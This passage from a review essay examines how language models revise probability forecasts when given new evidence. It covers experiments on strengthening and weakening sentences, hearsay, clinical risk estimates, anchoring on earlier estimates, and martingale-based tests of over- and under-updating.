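| Weakening | Down | Economists | −0.20 to −0.90 | 45% to 62% |
| Removal | Down | Record | −0.67 to −1.53 | 30% to 51% |
| Reversal, by negation | Down | Record | −1.35 to −3.04 | 9% to 34% |
| Reversal, by opposite | Down | Record | −1.57 to −3.76 | 4% to 29% |

If the model starts at a different probability, the experimenter applies the same shifts from there. The ranges overlap, so the experimenter still needs to check the order of the forecasts. A model that gives 32% after both removal and negation is within both ranges but has not distinguished a missing report from a bad one.

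If the opposite report lowers a forecast from 67% to 50%, the shift is −0.69. That is less than half the smallest acceptable shift, so the experimenter can call it under-updating without knowing the exact answer. If the forecast falls to 20% instead, the shift is −2.08. The update ratio is then 0.78 against the record's central estimate of −2.67, which looks like mild under-updating. But across the full range of estimates, the ratio could be anything from 0.55 to 1.32, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the model moved too little or too much.

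A single expected value is worth using only when the data estimate it precisely. The experimenter might require the margin of error to be at most a quarter of the expected shift. For the opposite report, the margin is 1.09 and the expected shift is 2.67, so the margin is 41% of the shift. For removal, it is 39%. Fifteen years of meetings provide too little data to meet the requirement in either case, so for the central-bank test the experimenter should report whether each forecast fell inside its range and give no update ratio. With 400 simulated runs of each version, a shift of 2.67 would easily meet the requirement.

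## Do models move the right way, and further on stronger evidence?

Language models usually move their probabilities in the right direction when someone writes the new evidence to point clearly one way. Jhang tested 13 models, two of them in two set-ups each, for a total of 15 configurations. The tests used everyday scenes from δ-SNLI, a collection of photo captions, hypotheses about the photos, and sentences that people wrote to strengthen or weaken each hypothesis. To illustrate, wet ground and people holding umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

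Two configurations ran on 240 caption-hypothesis pairs, and the other 13 ran on 120 of those pairs. For each pair, the model gave the probability of the hypothesis in three separate calls, one with the caption alone, one with a strengthening sentence added, and one with a weakening sentence added. The words "Here is something else you learned" introduced the added sentence.

Jhang's main measure averages the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one. If a model answers 60% at first, 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one, it has moved an average of 25 points in the right direction. The first answer cancels out, so the measure is half the gap between the other two and can hide a mistake. A model that goes from 60% to 80% after the strengthening sentence and from 60% to 65% after the weakening one still scores 7.5, although the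 second move is in the wrong direction. Jhang therefore also counted single moves.

Mean movement in the right direction ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points, and the effect was statistically significant in all 15 configurations. Six of them show the range of behaviour:

| Model | Mean movement (points) | Right way | No change | Wrong way | Wrong way after "Someone said that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
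| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 85% | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 20.0 | 55% | 29% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.6 | 66% | 20% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 75% | 9% | 16% | 19% |

The wrong-way rates overstate how often the models misread the evidence. When asked the same question twice, Qwen3 gave answers that differed by 9.6 points on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol's differed by 2.3. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 77% of the wrong-way moves were 10 points or less, so many of them were probably noise. The labels are also imperfect. When people checked the original collection, they judged that about 9% of the weakening sentences were strengthening. On some items, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved against the label.

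Other wrong-way moves reflect an unusual but defensible reading. In one scene, children watch a soda bottle, and in the added sentence it is "launched into the air" during a backyard game. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's probability fell from 90% to 5%, although it should have risen according to the label. Jhang thinks the model interpreted the bottle as a toy rocket, while the writer meant a bottle thrown by hand.

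Jhang did not compare the sentences with paraphrases, the control that Yang and colleagues recommend. But a general sensitivity to wording would not, on average, raise forecasts after one kind of sentence and lower them after the other. The larger limitation is that δ-SNLI records only which way each sentence should move a forecast, with no human estimate of how far. The 28.3 points for Gemini and the 17.6 for gpt-oss-120b could each be too much, too little or about right, and Jhang does not claim any of these.

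### Hearsay

A second version of each prompt replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". This reduced the mean movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Forecasts should move somewhat less on hearsay, because an unnamed person may be wrong. In the central-bank example, a speaker who is right 90% of the time, whether inflation was low or not, would lower the likelihood ratio from 3 to 2.33. The forecast should then rise from 40% to 61% instead of 67%, about a fifth less movement. In the seven configurations for which Jhang gives the comparison, hearsay reduced movement by roughly 5% to 25%. By this rough comparison, the models' forecasts moved about as much as they should if the anonymous "someone" were a fairly reliable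 source.

The increase in wrong-way moves is harder to justify. A source that is right more often than wrong should move a forecast less far, but never in the opposite direction. Yet the wrong-way rate rose in all seven of those configurations, including gpt-oss-120b. Jhang suggests that the models may have learned to read "someone said" as a hint of doubt, which people sometimes intend, or may have reasoned about the act of speaking instead of what was said.

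One scene shows two college football players during a game, and the weakening sentence says the players are all 10 years old. The 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as fact, but raised it to 100% when the prompt said "someone" had claimed it. Jhang interprets the rise as the model dismissing a claim that could not be true of college players. Dismissal alone doesn't explain the rise, though, because ignoring the claim would have left the estimate at 80%.

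Models also distinguish between named kinds of source. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence that contained the correct answer, attributed either to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post or private individual. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was more reputable, when the findings were newer, and when the evidence came from a controlled experiment rather than a witness's observation. Their accuracy didn't always rise with their confidence. It was higher with the anonymous sources, so the extra confidence in good sources was partly misplaced. All of the evidence supported the right answer, so the experiment could not reveal moves in the wrong direction like those Jhang found.

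### Making room for a response

Some of the "no change" answers in Jhang's test were probably given because the model's forecast was already near 0% or 100% and had little room to move further. When asked for a single number, Qwen3 answered at most 5% or at least 95% about 30% of the time, and OLMo-2 did so 42% of the time.

Jhang therefore asked the models for five estimates and a weight for how likely each one was, then took the weighted average. Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations. Their share fell from 30% to 4% for Qwen3, from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2 and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

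In gaining this, the two small models lost much of their response to the evidence. OLMo-2's mean movement fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points and Qwen3's from 18.6 to 10.7. Both models now almost always moved, but often the wrong way. OLMo-2's wrong-way rate after strengthening sentences rose from 17% to 41%. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean movement fell by only 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's did not fall measurably.

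Averaging is part of the cause, since it mixes the model's main estimate with less likely ones. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further in the right direction than the weighted average did, and the weighted average moved further than a plain average. Jhang noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. Anyone running a test with altered facts should first check any new answer format on evidence whose direction is known, because making answers less extreme doesn't help if the model also stops following the evidence.

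### Stronger evidence, larger moves

δ-SNLI doesn't grade its sentences by strength. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied strength as well as direction, using records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Half of the patients later needed a ventilator (a machine that breathes for the patient through a tube). At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the model estimated the chance that a patient would go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

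For the controlled test, Zeng and Zhang used 4,545 steps from one of these times to the next. They kept the patient's previous measurements and the model's own previous assessment, but replaced the new respiratory measurements with altered ones. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplemental oxygen. The improving versions changed each measurement by the same amount in the other direction, within physiological limits. The model was Qwen3-8B, run so that the same prompt always gave the same answer.

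| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Mean change, worsening | Mean change, improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The estimate rose in at least 97% of cases after worsening evidence and fell in 87% to 92% after improving evidence. As the evidence got stronger, the size of the move did not shrink at any step in 99.9% of the worsening series and 97.6% of the improving ones. Zeng and Zhang's count would include a series in which the model moved equally far all three times, but the rising averages show that this was not the usual pattern.

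This is strong evidence that Qwen3-8B can rank the three strengths, but the task made ranking easy. All three measurements always changed together and in the same direction, and a larger number meant stronger evidence every time. A forecaster reading a news report would first have to work out that "barely below forecast" is weaker than "far below forecast".

The model responded well to altered measurements, but it was still a poor forecaster. With a patient's real data and no earlier assessment in the prompt, its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. When a case in which ventilation followed within a day was paired with one in which it did not, the model had assigned the higher risk to the first case only 54.5% of the time.

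Evidence can also get stronger as it accumulates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 short items of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. Every model put more probability on the correct verdict with 16 items than with none, and the gain was statistically clear in 19 of 21 combinations of model and scientific field. A larger response to evidence is not always better, since Qwen3 without written reasoning moved furthest from its starting log-odds and had the worst Brier score.

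### Bad news moved the estimate further than good news

Worsening evidence moved Qwen3-8B's forecasts further than improving evidence did at every strength. The difference was 4.8 points for subtle changes, 12.1 for moderate ones and 19.7 for strong ones. A clinical model with this asymmetry might raise its risk estimate quickly when a patient worsens but lower it slowly as the patient recovers.

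Headroom could explain some of the difference, so Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the room above the earlier estimate and each fall by the room below it:

corrected asymmetry = rise/(100 − earlier estimate) − fall/(earlier estimate)

A rise from 20% to 60% and a fall from 20% to 10% each use half of the available room, so the corrected asymmetry is zero. After this correction, the asymmetry for subtle evidence reversed slightly (−0.030), with improving evidence having the larger effect. Worsening evidence still had the larger effect when the evidence was moderate (0.061) or strong (0.158). With strong evidence, forecasts used more of their available room in response to the worsening version in 67% of cases and to the improving version in 27%.

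The correction has a bias of its own, because Bayes' rule doesn't use up equal shares of the available room. Suppose that worsening evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and improving evidence a ratio of 1/4, so that the two are equally strong. A perfectly even-handed forecaster would then produce these results:

| Earlier estimate | After worsening | After improving | Raw asymmetry (points) | Corrected asymmetry | Change in log-odds |
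|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | +16 | −0.33 | +1.39 and −1.39 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | +1.39 and −1.39 |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | −16 | +0.33 | +1.39 and −1.39 |

Below 50%, this forecaster seems to favour bad news on the raw measure and good news on the corrected one. Above 50%, both errors reverse. Only the log-odds show that it treats the two kinds of evidence alike, so they would be a useful further check.

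Zeng and Zhang split the patients with strong evidence into four groups by the earlier risk estimate. The corrected asymmetry was 0.324 in the group with the lowest estimates, then 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 as the estimates rose. An even-handed forecaster would have a negative score in a low-risk group and a positive score in a high-risk group, so 0.324 probably understates the asymmetry in the lowest group, and 0.067 is little evidence of any asymmetry in the highest.

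Changing the scale cannot settle whether the two kinds of evidence were equally strong to begin with, because equal changes in a measurement need not be equally informative. A 7-point fall from an oxygen saturation of 96% is alarming, but a 7-point rise is impossible because saturation cannot exceed 100%. Lowering a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute by 14 would leave 8, unless the physiological limits prevented it, and Zeng and Zhang treat rates below 12 as abnormal in another part of the study. Part of the asymmetry may therefore be sound medical judgment. The patient records could help to test this by showing how often patients with each kind of change went on to need a ventilator.

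In this test, bad news always raised the forecast and good news always lowered it, so a simpler possible explanation is that the model raises forecasts more readily than it lowers them. Asking for the chance that the patient will *not* need a ventilator would separate the two explanations. Jhang's results give some reason to doubt a general preference for moving up. On everyday scenes, the same Qwen3-8B model's estimates rose by 15.9 points after strengthening sentences and fell by 21.3 after weakening ones, although those sentences were not matched for strength either.

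Other studies have found that models lean towards good news. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 scenarios, each in two inverted forms, and found that 14 leaned towards optimism and two, both from Anthropic, towards pessimism. It measured single judgments rather than how models revise them, and a model can be too optimistic at first and still respond more strongly to bad news than to good.

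*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones, but only when the prompt implied that the model was choosing between options. The pattern reversed for options the model had not chosen. An asymmetry found in one task may therefore not carry over to another. To check for one in interest-rate forecasts, an experimenter would need to pair each news item with a matched reversal and ask each question in both directions.

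### Evidence that should change little, and evidence that conflicts

Zeng and Zhang included two controls. When the prompt said that no new measurements were available, Qwen3-8B never changed its estimate. When the prompt repeated the previous measurements, the estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases and moved by an average of 0.7 points overall. Extra text alone therefore did not cause the large moves. But these controls were easy to pass, because the prompt contained the model's previous estimate and the model only had to repeat it.

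An irrelevant passage on a related subject is a harder control. Kim and colleagues compared the confidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o stated in their answers with no evidence and with several kinds of evidence. The conflicting version replaced every sentence of the supporting passage with one that conflicted with it. The mixed version kept the whole passage and added conflicting versions of half its sentences. The irrelevant version was a passage that belonged to another question. On science questions, the results were:

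| Evidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo, confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Half of the supporting passage | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Mixed | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

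Supporting evidence raised confidence, and half as much raised it less. But the irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect, lowered confidence more than the conflicting ones did. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant passages from a different field, such as solutions to maths problems for a science question, confidence stayed closer to its level with no evidence. An experiment that uses only passages from unrelated fields as controls could therefore miss this weakness. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by irrelevant text.

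The mixed passages had almost the same effect as purely supporting ones. A model that sees both versions of a fact may go with the one that fits what it already knows, which is another reason to replace the original fact in a reversal test.

The results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because the models stated confidence in *their own answer*, which could change along with the evidence. On maths problems, a conflicting solution raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model moved the right way if it switched to the wrong answer that the solution supported, but the wrong way if it kept its first answer and became more confident in it. Average confidence can't distinguish these cases. A forecast test avoids this problem by asking about the same event, such as a rate cut in March, whatever the evidence.

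### The pull of an earlier estimate

The prompt included the model's earlier assessment, so Zeng and Zhang also tested how much that assessment influenced the new estimate. They kept the patient's data fixed, left the rest of the earlier assessment blank, and set the earlier risk estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Across 4,574 cases, changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points. The same change raised the new estimate by 24.5 points in a separate group of patients, for whom the model forecast whether they would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

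An earlier estimate can be useful when it rests on evidence the forecaster no longer has. Here, the prompt already summarised the past 24 hours of measurements, and the earlier estimate was invented. It contained no information about the patient, so it should not have changed the new estimate at all. The new estimate was off by an average of 59 points when the invented one was far from what later happened, and by 33 when it pointed the right way.

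Adding the model's genuine earlier assessment to the prompt was also harmful on balance, making the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, compared with estimates made from the current data alone. Zeng and Zhang repeated this comparison with seven other models, of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and adding the earlier assessment raised the average error for all seven.

Two prompts that told the model to be careful reduced the influence of the earlier estimate by only a little over one point each. One instructed it to assess the current data before looking at the earlier assessment, and the other warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. The first had no clear effect on accuracy, and the second made it slightly worse.

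Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule for deciding when to keep the influence of the earlier assessment. The rule compares estimates made with and without the assessment to determine whether it raised or lowered the estimated risk. Each of seven respiratory measurements then scores +1 if it has clearly worsened since the previous time point, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise. The rule keeps the estimate made with the assessment only if the total score is large enough and points in the same direction as the assessment's influence. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made without the assessment.

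Suppose the earlier assessment raises a patient's estimated risk from 40% to 55%. Oxygen saturation has fallen by 3 points and oxygen flow has risen by 2 litres a minute, while the other five measurements have barely changed. The total is +2, so a rule that requires at least +2 keeps the estimate at 55%. If the breathing rate had also moved clearly back towards normal, the total would be +1 and the estimate would return to 40%.

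| Total required | Share of accuracy-changing estimates made worse | Share of all cases where the rule kept the assessment's influence |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | All |
| 2 or more | 47% | 5.6% |
| 3 or more | 42% | 1.7% |

If the same number of estimates had been kept at random, about 60% of them would have been worse, so the rule picks out better ones. But it rejects the earlier assessment in about 19 cases out of 20, and even with a required total of 2, the average error was no lower than without any earlier assessment. The influence of an earlier estimate is another reason to ask for each forecast in a new conversation.

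### Why direction looks worse on retrieved news

These results are far better than those from EvolveCast, where four of six small models matched the direction of the Metaculus crowd less than a third of the time. Model size can't be the main reason for the gap. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters matched the crowd's direction in about a quarter of cases, but a model of the same family and size moved an average of 19.4 points in the right direction in Jhang's test. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest agreement in EvolveCast, but moved 24.0 points in the right direction in Jhang's small trial of 29 pairs.

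The studies used very different evidence. People wrote Jhang's sentences to strengthen or weaken a particular hypothesis, and Zeng and Zhang chose measurements that bear directly on the need for a ventilator. Yuan and colleagues showed their models only a headline chosen by software. A headline such as "Governor speaks on the economy" is about the right subject but gives no reason to expect or doubt a rate cut.

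Jhang and EvolveCast also used different standards. Jhang compared each move with the label on the sentence the model had just read, whereas EvolveCast compared it with the crowd's whole movement between two dates. If only 40% of the headlines pointed the way the crowd moved, a model that read every headline correctly would agree with the crowd 40% of the time.

Experimenters could find out how much of the poor result comes from the models by having several people label the direction of each headline without seeing the crowd's forecasts. They would then score the models only on headlines where the labellers agreed. The models would probably do much better, since most of the opposing forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's experiment switched sides after an invented article with an obvious direction. But Zhang and Stadie's models were newer and larger than the ones in EvolveCast, and an article written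 to be decisive is easier to interpret than most real news.

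## Do models over-update or under-update?

Forecasts can all move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Psychologists have measured this error in people since the 1960s, and their findings help explain why experiments on language models seem to contradict each other.

### What people do

*Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes a problem with two bags of poker chips, one holding 700 red and 300 blue, the other 300 red and 700 blue. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically estimated between 70% and 80%, only 25% to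 41% of the correct shift in log-odds, and Edwards called this under-updating conservatism.

People can also move too far. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, separated the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins both leave three more heads than tails, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 77% in either case. People typically answered about 85% after the three spins and about 60% after the 17. They focused on the share of heads and paid too little attention to the number of spins.

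Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report that people generally update too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones. They attribute this to imprecise perception, because people who are unsure how strong a signal is treat it as closer to average than it is. Language models may do something similar. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, cite earlier work in which models, like people, over-reacted to weak signals in card-drawing tasks.

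In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that the more accurate forecasters in a geopolitical tournament tended to revise often and in small steps. This doesn't mean that forecasters should under-update, because small revisions can add up to a full one. Five revisions of 0.22 in log-odds total 1.10, the same as one full response to the inflation report. Most news is also weaker evidence than an inflation report, so it warrants a smaller revision.

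### Two ways to get the size wrong

An update can have the wrong size because the forecaster misjudges the new evidence or because it gives the wrong weight to its old forecast. Grether's α–β model, a standard tool in behavioural economics, separates the two errors:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Under Bayes' rule, α and β are both 1. If β is below 1, the forecaster gives too little weight to the evidence, and if α is below 1, it gives too little weight to its prior.

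A low α can make a forecaster appear to under-update on some facts and over-update on others. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90%, with α at 0.5 and β at 1. Its starting odds of 9 shrink to 3 before it takes the new fact into account. A supporting fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 brings the odds back to 9, so the forecast stays at 90% and the update ratio is 0, which looks like under-updating. An opposing fact with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 brings the odds to 1, or 50%, and the update ratio is 2, which looks like over-updating. An experimenter who tested only one kind of fact would see only one of these errors.

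Balanced evidence can show whether a forecaster ignores its prior, even when the likelihoods are unknown. If a forecaster starts at 90% and reads equal numbers of equally strong, independent facts on each side, it should end at 90%. If it moves to 50% instead, it has based its forecast on the count of new facts and ignored its prior.

### Simulated courts and repeated games

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Grether's model and several other updating rules in simulated trials. The cases came from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model playing the court read the evidence over three rounds, gave its probability of guilt and decided whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one version and last in the other.

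Without instructions on how to update, the larger models gave probabilities that correlated moderately with Bayesian ones in cases where the items of evidence were roughly independent. Like the coefficient Imran and colleagues used, a correlation does not measure how far the probabilities moved in response to the evidence.

The experiment produced responses that were too small only when prompts told the models to pull their Bayesian answer back towards a fixed reference belief. When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 22% of cases after a first round of evidence favourable to the defence and in 87% after a first round favourable to the prosecution. When it was told to pull its answer back, its rates were 2.5% and 26%, so the gap shrank from 65 points to 24. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap grew from 37 points to 48. These results measure how well models follow instructions, so they are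 not evidence that models under-update without such instructions.

The order of the evidence mattered even without such prompts. All the models convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a primacy bias, in which early evidence has too much influence. The two orders should produce different conviction rates while the court has read only part of the evidence, but the rates should be equal once it has read everything. Conviction rates also fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. That fall was a mistake if the weak items pointed to guilt, because even weak evidence of guilt should raise its probability a little, but not if they pointed to innocence.

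Repeated games let us measure updating more cleanly because the likelihoods are known. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played a simple two-action game against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt stated how often each type chose each action. Suppose the first type plays A 70% of the time and the second 40%. Each A has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and should raise the log-odds of the first type by 0.56. Neither type reacts to earlier rounds, so an A in round 10 should count as much as an A in round 1.

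For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope of observed shifts against expected ones was close to 1 in the early rounds and fell below 1 later. The correlation between observed and expected shifts also fell, to less than half its starting value by round 10. The pattern was similar for other models, and in a poker game and a hidden-identity game.

The slope for Llama describes the model's internal beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, called a linear probe, to predict the opponent's type from the activity inside the network. The model's stated beliefs were less accurate than its internal ones on four of the five quantities they compared, and in the early rounds they also followed Bayes' rule less closely. A forecaster can therefore state a poor number even when its internal estimate moves by the right amount, and a reversal test measures only the stated number.

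### Tests that need no likelihoods

Outside such games, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for most news. A series of forecasts on the same question can still show whether a forecaster updates too much or too little, because correct revisions are unpredictable. If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 70% next week, it already has reason to say more than 60% today. This is the averaging rule applied over time, and mathematicians call a sequence that obeys it a martingale.

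He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a regression across many questions:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × current forecast + error

The slope β₁ is the covariance of the revision and the current forecast, divided by the variance of the current forecast. If revisions average zero at every starting forecast, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, as they would if the forecaster had under-updated earlier. A negative slope means forecasts tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the forecaster had over-updated.

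Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions, and the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For one revision from p to q, where q averages p:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

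expected uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

If a model updates correctly, the movement in its forecasts equals, on average, the reduction in its uncertainty, regardless of what the evidence is or how strong it is. More movement than this suggests over-reaction, and less suggests under-reaction.

The central-bank example can illustrate both tests. It has 1,000 occasions, 450 of them with a low inflation report. On each occasion, three forecasters start at 40%, revise after the inflation report, and revise again to 0% or 100% when the bank announces its decision.

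| Forecaster | After a low report | After any other report | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement | Slope of the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 18% | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-updates | 85% | 5% | 0.365 | 0.240 | +0.125 | −0.39 |
| Under-updates | 50% | 32% | 0.213 | 0.240 | −0.027 | +1.69 |

The over-updating forecaster's slope is calculated from two averages. After a low report, its forecast is 85% but the bank cuts only 67% of the time, so its last revision averages −18 points. After any other report, its forecast is 5% and its last revision averages +13 points. Dividing the difference of about 32 points by the 80 points between the forecasts gives a slope of −0.39. Neither test used the likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25.

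In both tests, a fault in the starting forecasts can look like a fault in the updating. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% on one group of questions and at 10% on another, when 70% and 30% would have been right. Even if it weighs all later evidence perfectly, its forecasts for both groups will tend to move towards the middle. Once the outcomes are known, the slope is −0.5, as if the forecaster had over-reacted to the news.

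### Opposite results from the same test

He et al. applied their score to how a model's opinion drifts while it reasons. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, worked on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, on contested opinions from an online debating forum, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the text favoured one answer.

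With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive slope, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These slopes are per reasoning step, so their effect can accumulate. If two forecasts start 10 points apart, a slope of 0.037 would widen the gap to about 14 points after ten steps. On the forecasting questions, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores.

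Entrenchment was less clear when two copies of a model debated each other. None of the 18 slopes from debates on forecasting questions was statistically significant, and 12 were negative.

The model receives no new outside evidence during this kind of step-by-step reasoning, and He and colleagues leave the response to such evidence for later work. Part of the drift may also come from how models write. A model that starts with "this seems somewhat likely" and ends with a firm verdict has a positive slope even if its underlying estimate never changed. The result gives reason to distrust long reasoning that only strengthens a first impression, but it does not show that the same models would respond too weakly to a new inflation report.

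Akke and colleagues studied models that did receive new data, and found the opposite. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched for the best combination of ingredients or components in chemistry and protein design problems. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and then saw the recorded results. GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and estimated how probable that model thought it was that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

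Pooled over models and problems, the slope was negative and the excess movement was positive at every round. This held when the prompt named the chemicals, when it replaced the names with labels, and when it disguised the problem as a choice among cars, animals and trees. Mistaken initial beliefs about the chemicals therefore can't be the whole explanation. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

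Noisy measurement can produce a false finding of over-reaction, and Akke and colleagues corrected for it. Suppose GPT-5-mini happens to read a belief as 5 points too high. The recorded belief is then high, and the next recorded revision will probably be downward, because the reading error is unlikely to repeat. With noise of variance σ², a perfectly rational forecaster gets the slope

−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

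If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the reading errors one of 5 points, the slope is −0.06. Each revision also gains 2σ² of false movement. To remove the bias from the slope, Akke and colleagues used the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error plays no part in the revision:

corrected slope = Cov(revision, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief)

In 300 simulated runs of a rational forecaster with added noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that reading errors in different rounds are unrelated. If an error partly persists into the next round, some false over-reaction remains.

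He and colleagues did not correct for noise. Noise pushes the slope down, and their slopes were mostly positive, so noise cannot have created the entrenchment they found and may have hidden some of it. The two studies therefore still disagree after allowing for noise. The most obvious difference between them is that only one gave the models new data.

### Why one edit cannot be judged this way

For a single revision, the excess movement simplifies to

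(1 − 2 × old forecast) × (new forecast − old forecast)

The excess depends only on where the forecast started and ended. When a low inflation report correctly raises the forecast from 40% to 67%, the excess is +0.053. When any other report correctly lowers it to 18%, the excess is −0.044. The two cancel when weighted by their chances of 45% and 55%. A reversal that correctly takes the forecast from 67% to 18% has an excess of +0.16, which would look like strong over-reaction. A single revision that starts at exactly 50% has an excess of zero, however far it goes.

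A large set of reversals doesn't solve the problem, because the tests are valid only if good and bad news arrive as often as the current forecast implies, and an experimenter chooses which facts to reverse. If every edit reverses a fact that supports the likelier outcome, high forecasts should fall and low ones should rise, so even a flawless forecaster would have a negative slope.

The experimenter could show the forecaster both versions of the fact and apply the averaging rule again, weighting each forecast by the probability of its version. This requires knowing those probabilities, and a forecaster can satisfy the rule while still moving too far. The over-updating forecaster in the table gives 85% and 5%, which have a weighted average of 41%, almost exactly its prior. Its error appears only when later news, such as the bank's decision, brings the forecasts back.

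### Does explicit updating correct the size?

If models misjudge the size of an update, software could do the calculation instead. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built such a step into a system that invents hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code and looks for surprising results. Before the test, the system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. It asks another 30 times with the test results in the prompt, and then combines both sets of answers:

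belief before = (1 + "true" answers before) / 32

belief after = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / 62

Suppose the model answers "true" 27 times before seeing the results and 3 times after. The formula lowers the belief from 88% to 50%, although the second set of answers alone would put it near 10%. With equal numbers of samples, the formula always gives a belief about halfway between the two sets of answers. This would improve a model that moves about twice as far as it should, but worsen one that already moves too little. The second set of answers also reflects what the model believed beforehand, so the formula counts the prior twice. The weight given to the results depends on how many times the system asks, when it should depend on how informative the results are.

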